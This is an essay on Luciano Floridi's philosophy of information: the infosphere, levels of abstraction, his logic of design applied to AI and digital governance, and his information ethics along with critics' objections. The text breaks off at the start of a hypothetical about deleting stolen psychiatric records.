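# Floridi's infosphere as a design principle for AI governance, and the benefits and costs of AI for society

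## What Floridi means by the infosphere

The infosphere is the environment made up of all informational entities, online and offline, with their properties, processes and relations. It includes databases, paper archives, conversations and the people having them. Luciano Floridi, an Italian and British philosopher, has made the concept central to a theory of how societies should govern digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). He holds that people now live in an information environment they are creating without much of a plan, and that its design matters more than whatever the technology industry invents next.

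Floridi, born in Rome in 1964, trained as a historian of philosophy at La Sapienza, took a doctorate at Warwick and spent most of his career at Oxford, where he held a chair in the philosophy and ethics of information. He founded the philosophy of information, a field that asks what information is and applies ideas from computing to older philosophical problems. ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, a 2026 interview by a foundation for Italian researchers in North America, lists him as a professor of cognitive science at Yale, where he is founding director of the Digital Ethics Center, and a professor of sociology at Bologna. According to *Press*, the biographical page of his website, he has published more than 300 works and edits the journal *Philosophy & Technology*.

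### The word and its two senses

The economist Kenneth Boulding used the word "infosphere" in 1970. *An Illustrated Introduction to the Infosphere* (Van der Veer Martens, 2015) recounts that he divided the world into six spheres, including the biosphere and the atmosphere. His infosphere included conversation, books, broadcasts, sermons and lessons, along with whatever people learn by looking at the physical world. Each person or group was a node in this exchange of information. Boulding treated the infosphere as one segment of social life, but one with a good claim to be the dominant segment, because he thought that development of any kind is a learning process that depends on flows of information.

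Floridi came to the word independently in the 1990s, modelling it on "biosphere", and Van der Veer Martens considers his concept quite different from Boulding's. In his 1999 version, the infosphere is the whole system of services and documents, in any medium and of any size. By 2007 he also counted agents, both human and artificial, among its informational entities, and included their interactions, as he explained in *The Future Development of the Information Society*, a lecture to the Göttingen academy of sciences. Cyberspace is one region of this infosphere, which also includes offline and analogue spaces of information. This is the narrow sense of the word. In *Luciano Floridi*, an interview for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, Fontevecchia (2026) sums up the thinking behind it by saying that when the internet was young, Floridi described it as a place where people were going to live,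 while others described it as a new medium.

In the same lecture, Floridi presented the wide sense as a forecast. He expected ordinary objects to acquire chips and connections until the line between online and offline blurred and then vanished. One of his examples was a Nike shoe that exchanged data with an iPod. People would then find it natural to describe the whole world in informational terms, and "infosphere" would become "synonymous with Being", meaning everything that exists.

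The lecture also uses the term "ontological friction" to describe how the narrow infosphere changes. Floridi means whatever resists the flow of information in a region, including distance, noise, shortage of time or memory, and the quantity of data. On a scale from 0 to 1, a perfect firewall scores 1, and a society grows more porous as it approaches 0. The scale is illustrative, since Floridi defines its ends but gives no procedure for measuring values between them. Digital technology lowers friction because its tools and the material they work on have the same form. A program and the file it processes, for example, are both digital data. Floridi argues that as information becomes easier to find, ignorance becomes a weaker excuse, so people's responsibility for the state of the world grows.

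Critics have mostly objected to the wide sense. Rafael Capurro, another philosopher of information, joins Floridi in rejecting the doctrine that reality is fundamentally digital. But in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, he argues that Floridi replaces it with "a kind of informational Platonism" that is no less metaphysical. Whether this criticism is right depends on a method that Floridi borrowed from computer science.

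### Levels of abstraction

*The Logic of Design as a Conceptual Logic of Information* (Floridi, 2017) introduces the method with a conversation overheard at a party. Alice, a collector, says that "it" has an anti-theft device, stays in a garage and has had a single owner. Bob, who tinkers in his spare time, says that the engine is not the original, the paint is recent and the leather is very worn. Carol, an economist, says that the old engine consumed too much, the market value is stable and spare parts are expensive. They are probably discussing a second-hand car, though every remark would also fit a motorcycle or an aeroplane. Alice describes it as an owner would, Bob as a mechanic and Carol as an insurer. All three may be right, and their lists have no features in common.

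Formally, an observable is a variable of a declared type, together with a statement of the feature it stands for. For example, a price in pounds might stand for the car's market value. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Analysing a system at a level yields a model of the system, so the model depends on which observables someone chose. If Dave, a buyer, joins the party with a set that includes both Alice's and Bob's, he works at a lower (more detailed) level and can learn everything about the car that either of them can. Leaving such choices unstated can be expensive, and Floridi cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $125 million spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because engineers at Lockheed Martin used imperial units while NASA's team used metric ones.

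Floridi allows many correct descriptions of one thing, each relative to a level, but he insists that some serve a given purpose better than others. People choose a level for a purpose, so the levels can be ranked by how well they serve it. Someone who asks for a telephone number may or may not need the country code, depending on where she is calling from, but a string of letters is no use to her anywhere. Alice may be tall beside Bob and short beside a basketball team. Her height stays the same, and people can still argue sensibly about which comparison suits the question. An army that turns away recruits below a certain height has its own reason for choosing that height. Floridi calls his position "relationism" to distinguish it from relativism, the view that anything goes.

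This makes the wide sense of "infosphere" seem less extravagant. It can mean that people can describe everything at an informational level, a weaker claim than that everything consists of information. Floridi wrote in 2007 that the infosphere and people's ordinary surroundings differ only in level of abstraction, and in the 2017 article he declines to say what systems are in themselves. Yet the Göttingen lecture also refers to an "informational metaphysics" that people will come to embrace, so Capurro's criticism has some basis in the text. The dispute matters little for governance, because a regulator of data brokers or search engines needs only the narrow sense. The wide sense matters to Floridi's ethics, which grants some minimal moral worth to everything described as information.

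The appeal to purpose also has a more practical problem. A car buyer knows what she wants from a description, but the users, owners and regulators of a search engine want different things from it, and the method provides no way to choose among them. Requiring each party to state which features it is counting, as the method allows, would settle some disputes, but not those over whose purpose should prevail.

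### Inforgs and life "onlife"

At the informational level, Floridi calls people inforgs, or connected informational organisms. An inforg has an ordinary human body in a changed environment, unlike a cyborg, which has machinery built into its body. Floridi illustrates the change by comparing a dishwasher's panel, through which the machine enters the user's world, with a digital interface, through which the user enters the infosphere. *Hyperhistory, the Emergence of the MASs, and the Design of Infraethics* (MASs are multi-agent systems, such as states and international bodies) places the inforg at the end of a series of demotions of humanity. Copernicus moved humanity from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the living world and Freud from the centre of its own mental life. Computing brings a fourth revolution, in which people find that they share an informational environment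 with other agents, some of them artificial.

Floridi calls the way inforgs live "onlife". In his 2018 article *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, he compares it to an estuary, where river and sea mix and it is a misunderstanding to ask whether the water is sweet or salty. Information societies are like the mangroves that grow in this brackish water. For example, when a driver follows her phone's directions along a real road, the question of whether she is online has no useful answer.

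A society becomes a mature information society when it depends on information technology to function and takes this for granted. *The Green and the Blue* (Floridi, 2020) defines such a society by its members' assumption that digital technology is simply there. Floridi has compared this assumption to that of a hotel guest in Paris, who does not ask whether the tap water is drinkable and would notice only if it were not. *Hyperhistory* judges dependence by vulnerability to cyber attack, which can threaten the life of a society only if that society can no longer unplug its information technology without shutting itself down.

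Floridi draws large conclusions from this, including that political thought needs new foundations. Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, doubts that the premise supports them. In *The information society*, he calls the mature information society a "grand narrative" and asks whether digitalisation really justifies a philosophical paradigm shift. His doubt is fair, since coal, steel and plastics also changed how people lived. Floridi therefore needs a reason to think that digital technology changes the world in a different way.

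### What digital technology takes apart

Floridi's reason is that digital technology "re-ontologises", a verb he coined for re-engineering a system so radically that its intrinsic nature changes. In *Digital's Cleaving Power and Its Consequences*, Floridi (2017) describes how the digital cuts apart features of the world that people had assumed were inseparable and pastes together features they had never thought to join.

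Floridi's plainest example of digital technology separating things is presence and location. A person in a coffee shop can be interactively present on a Facebook page, and if presence is all she cares about, it hardly matters which coffee shop she is in. Banks, bookshops and libraries, which used to supply both at once, now have to find another use for their premises. Law and territory have also separated. Since roughly the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, a ruling has applied as far as the borders of the authority that made it. But when the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a right to be forgotten, Google could remove links from its European sites while users could still find them on its American site, one click away. Floridi adds that digital technology separates use from ownership and, in the case of AI, successful problem-solving from intelligence. Digital technology also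 joins things. It has fused a person's identity with her data, so European law now discusses data protection in terms of human dignity.

Floridi singles out digital technology for two reasons, taken together. First, it can stand between two other technologies and may leave people out of the process altogether, as when a computer controls a robot building a car. An axe, by contrast, stands between a person and nature, and an engine between a person and another technology. Second, digital technology creates environments that people then inhabit. Floridi needs both reasons because in 2007 he had granted that nanotechnology and biotechnology also re-ontologise the world.

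Some of Floridi's examples overstate how new these separations are. The telephone had already let people be present by voice in rooms they had never entered, and tenants used houses they did not own long before people streamed films. But his purpose requires only the weaker claim that digital technology makes such separations easy and common, so arrangements that once seemed unavoidable become matters of choice. He compares this to cutting a sheet of paper, because a single uncut sheet allows little, but two halves can be arranged in several ways. He uses "design" to mean choosing among arrangements to meet a set of requirements, and he has worked out a logic of requirements to go with it. He calls the present the age of design, after ages that leaned more on discovery and invention, but he adds that the design still lacks a "human project for our digital age".

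### Governance before innovation

This idea leads to Floridi's 2018 claim that the real challenge is now "the governance of the digital" rather than digital innovation. He concedes that innovation disrupts work, health, education and much else, but he thinks the question of what comes next is a distraction. He argues that the world moves from wholly analogue to partly digital only once, and that the people alive now are the last who will have seen it before the change. Later generations, in his view, will judge them by the foundations they laid. He uses "governance" broadly, to cover ethics and law as well as the policies, procedures and standards by which organisations manage information. He had worked on governance in the narrower sense in 2016, when he co-chaired the work on a data science ethical framework for the British Cabinet Office.

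Floridi points out that people who say rules always arrive too late often also warn that bad legislation could kill innovation entirely. If law can do that much damage, he argues, it is not powerless, and society can stop chasing technology and start to lead it. The argument proves less than he wants, because being able to wreck an industry does not mean being able to steer it. But it does rule out the excuse that nothing can be done. Floridi has held this position as AI has advanced. The headline of Fontevecchia's interview is his advice that people should not try to slow AI but should take it up intelligently and critically.

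If the infosphere can be designed, we need a standard for judging designs, and Floridi admits that he has no settled one. Sustainability is the standard for the biosphere, so he looks for its counterpart in the analogy *biosphere : sustainability = infosphere : x*. For x he uses "social preferability", which he calls a placeholder for a better idea. He accepts that finding one may take time, noting that almost twenty years separated "the tragedy of the commons" (1968) from "sustainable development" (1987).

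The other open question is what disadvantages the design will have, and for whom. In Göttingen, Floridi warned that the digital divide would become a chasm within rich and poor countries alike, and that societies were preparing the ground for "digital favelas". By 2018 he also worried that a public backlash against bad solutions might lead people to reject good ones.

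## How a purpose becomes a blueprint

Floridi sets out his logic of requirements in *The Logic of Design as a Conceptual Logic of Information*, the 2017 article that also explains levels of abstraction. By a "conceptual logic" he means an account of a system's structure and workings, whatever the system is made of. Such an account of a watch would describe its mechanism. Floridi instead wants to explain how someone gets from needing to know the time to having a plan for a watch. He thinks philosophers have studied existing systems closely but left that step to practitioners' rules of thumb.

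### Kant, Hegel and the designer

Floridi contrasts design with two older ways of modelling a system, which he traces to Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel, though he warns that he is simplifying both. A Kantian model deals with the past and gives a system's conditions of possibility, meaning what must have been the case for the system to exist. It suits the natural sciences. A Hegelian model deals with the present and gives the conditions of stability and instability, meaning the opposing forces that hold a system together or push it into a new state. Floridi associates it with history, law, economics and politics. Both kinds of model describe a system that already exists, but a designer starts with the model and uses it as a blueprint for a system that doesn't exist yet. She therefore needs to know the conditions of feasibility, meaning what would allow someone to build the system.

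It is tempting to get a logic of design by running Kant's method backwards. Floridi explains with a pizza why this fails. A diner can work back from the pizza on her plate to its ingredients and a general baking recipe. But a cook who starts from the same ingredients and recipe might make a deep-pan pizza, a Neapolitan one or a Roman one, and the diner's pizza may not be the best of them. Kant's method, as Floridi reads it, works only if the route is unique in both directions, which he writes as an equation:

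[conditions of possibility = requirements of feasibility] ↔ [designed system]

One set of conditions would then determine one system, and that system would lead back to the same conditions. Floridi thinks this hardly ever happens in design. He finds a different fault in attempts to design with Hegel's method, the most famous of which is Karl Marx's. Marx's transitions from one political order to the next are supposed to be both necessary and open to steering, but nobody needs a blueprint for a stage of society that has to come anyway.

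In law, describing a system is easy to confuse with designing one. The jurist Hans Kelsen traced the authority of a legal system to a "basic norm", and Floridi finds it unclear whether this norm helps to reconstruct existing law or serves as a plan for future law. He suggests that people have historically alternated between the two, building a system from a blueprint, later modelling the result, and then using the model as the blueprint for a reform.

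Scholars of Kant and Hegel could object to these brief summaries, but the case for a separate logic of design depends only on the point about the pizza, that many different systems can satisfy the same set of conditions.

### From purpose to requirements

Floridi divides the process into five phases, adapted from the American Institute of Architects. In the first, originate, someone realises that a purpose calls for a new system. For example, a household whose food is spoiling needs a way to keep it. In the second, focus, she defines the requirements that the system must meet. She models those requirements in the third phase, design, and constructs the system in the fourth, build. In the fifth, use, the system starts to serve its purpose or fails to. The architects call this last phase "occupy", but Floridi renamed it to cover things other than buildings.

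After a bad result in any phase, the designer may have to go back as far as phase 1. Someone making a web page may repeat this cycle several times for one customer. Greek builders refined the Doric, Ionic and Corinthian orders by the same kind of trial and error, but much more slowly. Because designers return to earlier phases, design includes repairing and repurposing what already exists as well as making new things. The same applies to governance, since a legislature that takes up search engines or social networks has to work with systems already in use.

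During the later phases, the designer checks whether she is building the system in the right way (verification) and whether it is the right system for its users (validation). A refrigerator that holds exactly the temperature in its specification passes verification, but it fails validation if the household needed a freezer.

Floridi locates the logic of design in the step from phase 2 to phase 3, because that is where the designer infers a system from the requirements it must meet. He draws on systems engineering, where a specification is an explicit, non-empty, finite and complete set of requirements. Completeness is hard to achieve for anything less well defined than a kitchen appliance. Functional requirements define what the system does, such as keeping a refrigerator's compartment at a constant temperature a few degrees above the freezing point of water. Non-functional requirements define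 what the system is. For a refrigerator, the main one is a thermally insulated compartment that people can easily reach into. Engineers also use "requirements" for resources such as money or computing power, but Floridi treats these as practical limits and leaves them out of his logic.

The distinction is also useful in data protection. "The system must delete a user's data on request" is a functional requirement. "The system must hold no personal data" is a non-functional one, and it would make the deletion rule unnecessary. Lawmakers can therefore regulate how a badly designed system behaves or require a different design.

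### What requirements leave open

To write the inference down, Floridi starts from first-order logic, the standard formal logic of objects and their properties. There, A ╞ Γ means that a structure A makes every sentence in the set Γ true. By analogy one could write S ╞ {R1, …, Rn} for a system S that satisfies n requirements. Floridi rejects this because, read literally, it would mean that the system necessitates its requirements, whereas in design the requirements come first and lead to the system. So he turns the sign round:

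{R1, …, Rn} ╡ S

He reads this as "the requirements sufficientise S". They make S a sufficient solution without making it the only one. His example is a request for something that seats one person:

{seat, one-person} ╡ Chair
{seat, one-person} ╡ Stool
{seat, one-person} ╡ Pouf

Nobody can deduce the stool from the request, since the pouf would have met it equally well. Floridi calls the step from the request to the stool "conduction", and distinguishes it from induction, which generalises from cases, and abduction, which infers the best explanation of some evidence.

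Each requirement can be thought of as a filter on all the systems anyone could build, and the candidates are the systems that pass every filter. If the requirements contradict one another, nothing passes, and Floridi writes the empty set on the right. His example is a perpetual motion machine, so he seems to count conflicts with physics as well as logical contradictions. If there are no requirements, everything passes, so the list doesn't help the designer. If exactly one system passes, Floridi calls the case "degenerate", in the sense that a point is a degenerate circle with a radius of zero. He suggests that {seat, one-person, back} leaves only the chair.

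Floridi compares a system designed under no requirements to a drug that cures everything, but such a drug would have to meet every requirement. The requirements {seat, one-person, back} have a unique solution only if all chairs count as one thing, and a furniture maker would distinguish rocking chairs, armchairs and wheelchairs. Whether a list of requirements has only one solution therefore depends on the level of abstraction at which people describe the candidates.

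Filtering by requirements also differs from deduction in a way that Floridi does not spell out. Adding a requirement can rule out a system, as requiring a back rules out the stool and the pouf, but it can never let a new one in, whereas adding a premise to a valid argument never removes a conclusion.

Suppose a publisher wants a news recommender, the software that picks which stories each reader sees, to help people keep up with events. It requires the system to rank stories for each reader, cover several topics and update every hour. Several systems could do this. One predicts clicks from past reading. Another lets readers choose their topics and has editors set the order within each. A third gives every story an editor's score for importance, then adjusts for where the reader lives. These systems would produce very different front pages. If the publisher adds that the system must keep no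 record of what anyone reads, the click predictor is ruled out. If it then also requires ranking by each person's reading history, no system can meet all the requirements.

The publisher can verify the hourly updates from its logs. Validation is harder because the publisher would have to find out whether readers keep up with events. If they don't, it might have to return to phase 2 or to the purpose itself.

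### Who makes the choice

Requirements rule out some designs, and somebody must then choose among the rest. Several designs may remain even if the designer insists on efficiency, meaning that no requirement could be better met without another being met less well. Floridi calls this choice a matter of policy, by which he means applying a deliberate set of principles to reach a desired outcome. He concludes that designed systems always "encapsulate autonomy and choice, even if implicitly and inadvertently".

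A publisher whose recommender favours outrage therefore cannot blame the requirements unless it can show that no other system would have met them. A regulator can ask for the requirements, the alternatives that also met them, and the publisher's reason for choosing the system it built. A team that copies a standard ranking method without considering others has still, if inadvertently, made a decision on behalf of its readers.

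*Information and design* (Gorichanaz, Furner and colleagues, 2020) is a symposium on Floridi's 2019 book *The Logic of Information*, which includes his logic of design. Tim Gorichanaz, an information scientist at Drexel University, asks there whether defining the requirements, the constraints and the level of abstraction is itself a design problem. Floridi replied that he hoped to return to Gorichanaz's comments on design, but he had already granted part of the point in his 2017 article, which describes identifying requirements as a matter of analysis, sometimes of necessity and sometimes of choice. Dr. Seuss, for example, wrote *Green Eggs and Ham* with only 50 different words because he had a $50 bet with Bennett Cerf, not because children's books required it. A publisher that lists "rank stories for each reader" as a requirement is also making a choice, one that rules out a front page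 that is the same for everyone, so whoever writes the requirements has much of the power over the design.

Regulators also write such lists. A rule with few requirements leaves most of the policy choice to the company, and adding requirements returns some of that choice to the regulator. In his replies to Gorichanaz and colleagues, Floridi observes that the range of good solutions narrows as constraints and requirements increase. He uses this to explain why people around the world, often independently, came up with similar stools, tables and blades. If a regulator's list allows only one system, the regulator has designed the product.

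### Users, forerunners and truth

Floridi treats a designer's understanding of what she has made as a distinct kind of knowledge, "maker's knowledge". Alice has just put two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee, so she knows it is sweet without being told. But she doesn't know from making it whether Bob wanted sugar. Relying on designers has the same problem, because they can match a system carefully to its requirements while neglecting the people who will use it and the circumstances of its use. An engineer may know exactly how a recommender weighs a click but not know how a year of its suggestions affects someone's picture of the world.

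In the symposium by Gorichanaz and colleagues, however, Betsy Van der Veer Martens argues that both players in a chess game are makers, and that if Bob misreads Alice's move, even his knowledge of his own reply is in doubt. People who use a click-driven recommender are in a similar position, because their clicks help make the system they are using.

The best reply is that the five phases do include users. Validation tests the finished system against their needs, and the loops let designers revise the requirements in response to what users report. Van der Veer Martens also points out that some fields have the opposite bias. Library and information studies, she writes, has concentrated so heavily on users that the relevance of maker's knowledge to the field is almost unknown. Still, Floridi's theory allows a designer to consult users in phase 2 but doesn't require it, so they may not be involved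 until the system has been built.

Another complaint is that little of this is new. The economist Herbert Simon had already discussed a logic of design in *The Sciences of the Artificial* and concluded that first-order logic could not supply it. Gorichanaz and colleagues trace "conduction" to the philosopher Carl Wellman, who used it in 1971 for moral arguments that combine independent reasons, none of them decisive. Wellman's notion seems to fit a later step better than the one Floridi applies it to. Choosing between a stool and a chair involves weighing such reasons, but checking whether a stool seats one person does not.

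Floridi concedes that the search for a logic of design is old and presents his article as a first step. When he discussed the difference with Simon at Carnegie Mellon, they agreed that Simon wanted a logic for finding the right answers and Floridi one for designing the right questions. That describes his ambition fairly, but he explains much less about how to arrive at good requirements than about what follows once a designer has them. Gorichanaz identifies a more solid gain, which concerns what design theorists call "wicked problems". These are supposed to have neither a single correct solution nor a clear definition, but the stool and the pouf show that a well-defined request can still have several good answers. This is encouraging for regulators, since it means that lasting disagreement over solutions doesn't justify stating the problem vaguely.

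Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at Göttingen, raises a more basic objection in the volume of debate on Floridi's *The Green and the Blue*. She disputes his claim that philosophy itself is conceptual design. Floridi holds that philosophical questions are open, meaning that informed, rational and honest people can go on disagreeing after all the observations and calculations are in. Philosophers should therefore design answers to suit a purpose, as engineers design refrigerators. Misselhorn objects that this gives up the aim of showing that an answer is true. She imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. Paula and Paul, who are equally good at mental arithmetic, arrive at 31 and 33 euros a head, and once they notice the difference, neither has good reason to stick to their own figure. Similarly, if philosophers know that the case against their view is as good as the case for it, they have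 no good reason to stick to that view.

Misselhorn also tests the theory on free will. Legal philosophers could design a concept of free will and build criminal law on it, and by the standard of maker's knowledge they would then know that people have free will. Others, inspired by neuroscience, could design a concept on which nobody has free will, and by the same standard they would know that nobody has it. She argues that the two camps cannot keep to separate levels of abstraction, because doubts raised in one field spread to others. For example, the neuroscientist Gerhard Roth has called for a reform of criminal law because he is sceptical about free will.

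Floridi answered that he had learned nothing from these objections and that they were "not even wrong". He defended one example, insisting that "should I wear my hair shorter?" is a philosophical question, though not a very interesting one. He declined to engage with most of the rest. Misselhorn correctly replied that he had not addressed her arguments.

Part of her case has a better answer. The restaurant bill has a correct total, so at least one of the friends who disagree about it has made a mistake. But whether to furnish a hall with chairs or stools may have no correct answer, and two competent designers can disagree without either being mistaken. This supports the logic of requirements as an account of artefacts and institutions, but it doesn't show that we have maker's knowledge about free will or any other fact on which a design relies. For example, finding out whether a recommender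 narrows what people read takes evidence, whatever its makers intended. One can therefore accept Floridi's account of design and still agree with Misselhorn that philosophy has to do more than design concepts.

Misselhorn also worries that talk of redesigning political thought feeds "technological solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as mainly technical ones. She thinks Kant's work on dignity, Jürgen Habermas's on the public sphere and John Rawls's on justice already supply the norms that information societies need, and that the hard part is getting them into law and politics. The logic of requirements is compatible with this, since a designer can put respect for readers' autonomy on her list in phase 2. But the logic gives the designer no reason to include it, and no way to settle the matter with people who would leave it off.

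## What makes one state of the infosphere better than another

Floridi's theory of information ethics can help a designer decide which requirements to include. It holds that everything, described as information, has some minimal moral worth, and that one state of the infosphere is better than another if the things in it are more intact and more fully developed. Floridi began publishing the theory in 1999 as a foundation for computer ethics, which otherwise looked like a loose collection of problems about hacking, piracy and privacy.

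### Starting from the patient

Most ethical theories start from the agent, the one who acts, and ask about her duties, her motives or the results of her actions. Information ethics starts from the patient, meaning whatever the action affects. In *Information Ethics, Its Nature and Scope*, Floridi discusses a hacker who breaks into a computer system and then makes no use of what he finds. The hacker has a defence if ethics is about how people use information, but the system, which is the patient here, has been breached whatever he does next.

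Floridi borrows from object-oriented programming, which packages data with the operations that can act on them, to describe every possible patient in the same terms. *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* gives the example of a chess pawn, which consists of data, such as its colour and position, and a few rules about how it moves, captures and becomes another piece. Players who lose the wooden pawn can replace it with a cork and carry on, because the pawn that matters to the game is an informational object. One can describe a person this way too, without implying that she is nothing more. An action is then a message that changes the state of one object and, through it, the state of others. Floridi's example is an abused child who grows up to be an abuser.

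### From human worth to everything

Floridi starts from Kant, who held that free and rational beings have dignity and that everything else has only a price. As Floridi reads him, beings deserve respect if and only if they can show it. Floridi tests this view on Mary, a human being born brain-dead, who will never be capable of a free action. Most people feel that she still deserves some respect, and he thinks a Kantian cannot explain why.

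The Kantian could deny that Mary deserves any respect, but then people could dispose of her organs as they liked. He could argue that it is logically possible for her to be free, but the same is true of a chicken. He could call her potentially free because she is human, but Floridi answers that people can lose a potential. A man who loses his legs, for example, is no longer a potential marathon runner. The Kantian could also say that Mary would have been free in normal circumstances, but that shows only that she would have deserved respect in those circumstances.

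Floridi concludes that Mary's claim must rest on something more general than freedom. In object-oriented programming, a class of objects has some features of its own and inherits others from a broader class. In his example, persons have freedom as a feature of their own and inherit the capacity to feel from animals, so people can respect Mary as a living organism with feelings. This is an odd description of someone who is brain-dead, and Floridi soon moves to a more general level. He writes that even Mary's corpse has a claim to respect, as Hector's did in the *Iliad* when Apollo condemned Achilles for abusing it.

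Floridi then turns to things that were never alive. He cites the two giant Buddhas of Bamiyan in Afghanistan, a geologists' code against disfiguring rocks with painted numbers, and UNESCO's protection of oral traditions. People, animals, corpses, statues and rocks are all informational objects, so he makes being one the minimal condition for moral worth. Any narrower boundary, such as one around living things, seems arbitrary to him.

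A second argument for the same conclusion starts from the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor's claim that every organism has a good of its own because others can benefit or harm it. Floridi replaces "benefit or harm" with "enhance or damage", so that statues and databases qualify too, provided that their existence is a good thing. In *There's something about Mary*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma rightly objects that Floridi never defends this last step, which is the one that most needs defending.

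Floridi gives information objects a small worth of their own, which other considerations can override. His scale of respect runs from careful attention to a customer profile up to absolute respect for human dignity, and he puts moral agents at the top because they can improve the infosphere. His general instruction is "Respect information objects for their own sake, if you can".

### The four laws

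Four laws state the duties that follow. Floridi and Sanders (1999), in *Entropy-based Information Ethics*, written with the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, number them from zero:

0. Do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
1. Prevent entropy in the infosphere.
2. Remove entropy from the infosphere.
3. Promote the welfare of information by extending its quantity, improving its quality and enriching its variety.

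Entropy here means the destruction, corruption or impoverishment of informational entities. Burning a library increases entropy, and so does letting errors build up in a database.

Floridi also grades actions by which laws they satisfy or break. Breaking a lower-numbered law is worse, so causing damage is worse than failing to improve things. An action deserves praise if it satisfies law 0 and at least one other law, and the best action satisfies all four. An action that satisfies only law 0 leaves the level of entropy unchanged, and is either morally neutral or equally good and bad. Floridi is less clear about how laws 1 to 3, the positive laws, compare. He writes that the four laws are in order of increasing moral value, but a little later that none of the positive laws has a higher status than another.

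Taken strictly, law 0 would count against almost everything people do, since even building a house destroys whatever grew on the site. Floridi therefore allows for "balanced" goodness. He says most good actions cause some entropy but leave the infosphere better than before. He compares the good agent to a gardener, who changes the environment for the better and so has to know a great deal about it. The theory has no bias in principle against genetically modified food or human cloning, but it is opposed to ignorance of their consequences. To call an action balanced, though, someone has to compare the damage with the improvement.

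### Entropy as a measure of evil

Floridi and Sanders looked for a mathematical way to make such judgements, limiting themselves to cyberspace. In physics and communication theory, entropy has an absolute definition, which reflects the variety of states a system can be in. They thought ethics needed a more flexible definition, because the same event may be good in one situation and bad in another. The person reading an email may be its proper recipient or an eavesdropper, and a change to stored files may be an improvement or the work of a virus. So they proposed an "entropy structure", a mathematical statement of what counts as good and bad structure in a given setting. Evil actions increase entropy relative to that statement, and good actions decrease it.

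One might rank a state in which only the treating doctors can open a hospital record above a state in which anyone can. Posting the records online would then increase entropy. But a campaigner for total openness could rank the two states the other way, and the same act would decrease entropy. The mathematics can show whether each party applies its own ranking consistently, but not which ranking to choose.

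Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that without a prior view of good and bad structure, the notion of entropy "is in danger of becoming circular". Their proposal makes that prior view explicit, which is useful because people can then argue about it. But a designer cannot discover which states of the infosphere are better by calculating their entropy, because someone has to decide which are better before the calculation can start.

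### Whether everything has worth

The philosopher Philip Brey (2008) accepts much of the theory in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* He agrees that Kant's circle of moral concern is too small and that at least some inanimate objects deserve respect, but he denies that they must therefore have intrinsic value. People respect a flag for what it stands for and a neighbour's hammer because it is useful to the neighbour. A rock or a painting may likewise deserve respect for what it means to people living now or later. Brey would rebuild information ethics on this basis, so that many inanimate things, though not all, deserve respect because of their value to persons. Himma similarly says that even if his dog had no moral standing, other people would owe a duty to him, rather than to the dog, not to kick it.

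Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, a collection of replies to critics, answers that Brey has the argument backwards. He says that things deserve respect because they have intrinsic value, and that he never meant to infer the value from the respect. The passages about Mary and the Buddhas do read like such an inference, but without it he still needs a reason to believe in the value. He responds by shifting the burden of proof, arguing that people should treat everything as valuable until "proven guilty" because one needs good reasons to start hating something but not to start loving it. He also points out that many societies failed to see the worth of slaves, women and foreigners, so what people normally value is a poor guide to what has value.

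Two years later, Floridi (2010) presented the case as a wager in *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework*. He argues that if people respect the non-living world and it turns out to have no worth, they will have done nothing wrong, and if it does have worth, they will have been better moral agents. The wager leaves out the fact that money, storage and attention used for one thing are not available for another. Minimal respect is useful to a designer only if it sometimes changes a decision, and when it does, somebody loses something.

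Brey also argues that the theory makes everything equal. If things have worth simply as informational objects, then a person is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste, and Shakespeare no more than pulp fiction. Floridi replies that this is like hearing that all physical things take up space and concluding that they are all the same size. He holds that everything has some worth but some things have much more, and that destroying an entity may even be "mandatory".

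That reply deals with the charge of equality, but it doesn't explain where the differences in worth come from. Himma observes that people treat a stillborn child with more reverence than a miscarried fetus, and with far more than a rock, although all three are equal as informational objects. Floridi can explain the difference by appealing to life, sentience or rationality, but a rival theory can do the same without claiming that everything has worth as information, so that claim doesn't help explain the ranking. Himma also thinks that the argument from Mary could support the opposite conclusion. Someone who learns that respecting her corpse commits him to respecting nuclear weapons and heaps of garbage might reasonably decide that he owes the corpse nothing.

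In another objection, Himma takes an informational object to be a set of propositions that describe a thing. Nobody can damage a proposition, so on this reading nobody could break the four laws. Floridi dismisses Himma's paper in an endnote as a good example of the confusions about information ethics. He answers the objection properly in his 2010 replies, where he tells another critic that he means things themselves, understood as patterns, not descriptions of them. People can destroy a pattern, so the objection fails, though Floridi had invited it by calling the real pawn "a mental entity".

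Capurro's *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* argues that value arises from people's dealings with one another and is not a property of things. Diamonds are worth a lot because of the part they play in those dealings. People have dignity rather than this kind of value, since they are the ones who do the valuing. Floridi replied that to value something may be to recognise a worth it already has, and asked whether a person whom nobody valued would have none. Capurro answered that he had kept persons and things apart from the start, and that if valuing were mere recognition, the stock market would be obsolete. Neither example settles much. Share prices depend on buyers, but Floridi's claim is about moral worth. And even if a neglected person has worth, it doesn't follow that a neglected rock does too.

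Doyle (2010), in *A critique of information ethics*, would limit moral concern to beings that can suffer or have preferences. He finds no good argument for going further, only a historical trend towards including more kinds of beings. Floridi replies that he never offered the trend as an argument, although his article on intrinsic value calls it "the historical argument". In one of his stronger replies, he compares pain to the yellow light that comes on when a dishwasher is low on salt. The light matters only because it signals a lack of salt, and he suggests that pain matters because it signals damage to the organism. But unlike the light, which makes no difference to the dishwasher, pain is bad for whoever feels it, even if it leaves no damage.

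Floridi also asks which universe readers would rather live in, one where people care only about their own pains and pleasures or one where they consider the well-being of everything. Most readers would choose the second. But he leaves out a third, where people care about the suffering and preferences of others and protect valleys and libraries for the sake of those others. This third universe is much closer to what Doyle defends.

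### Deleting a harmful dataset

Suppose a research group holds the only surviving copy of psychiatric records stolen from a clinic. The group is using the records, which include patients' names, to train software that predicts relapses. The patients want the group to delete the records.

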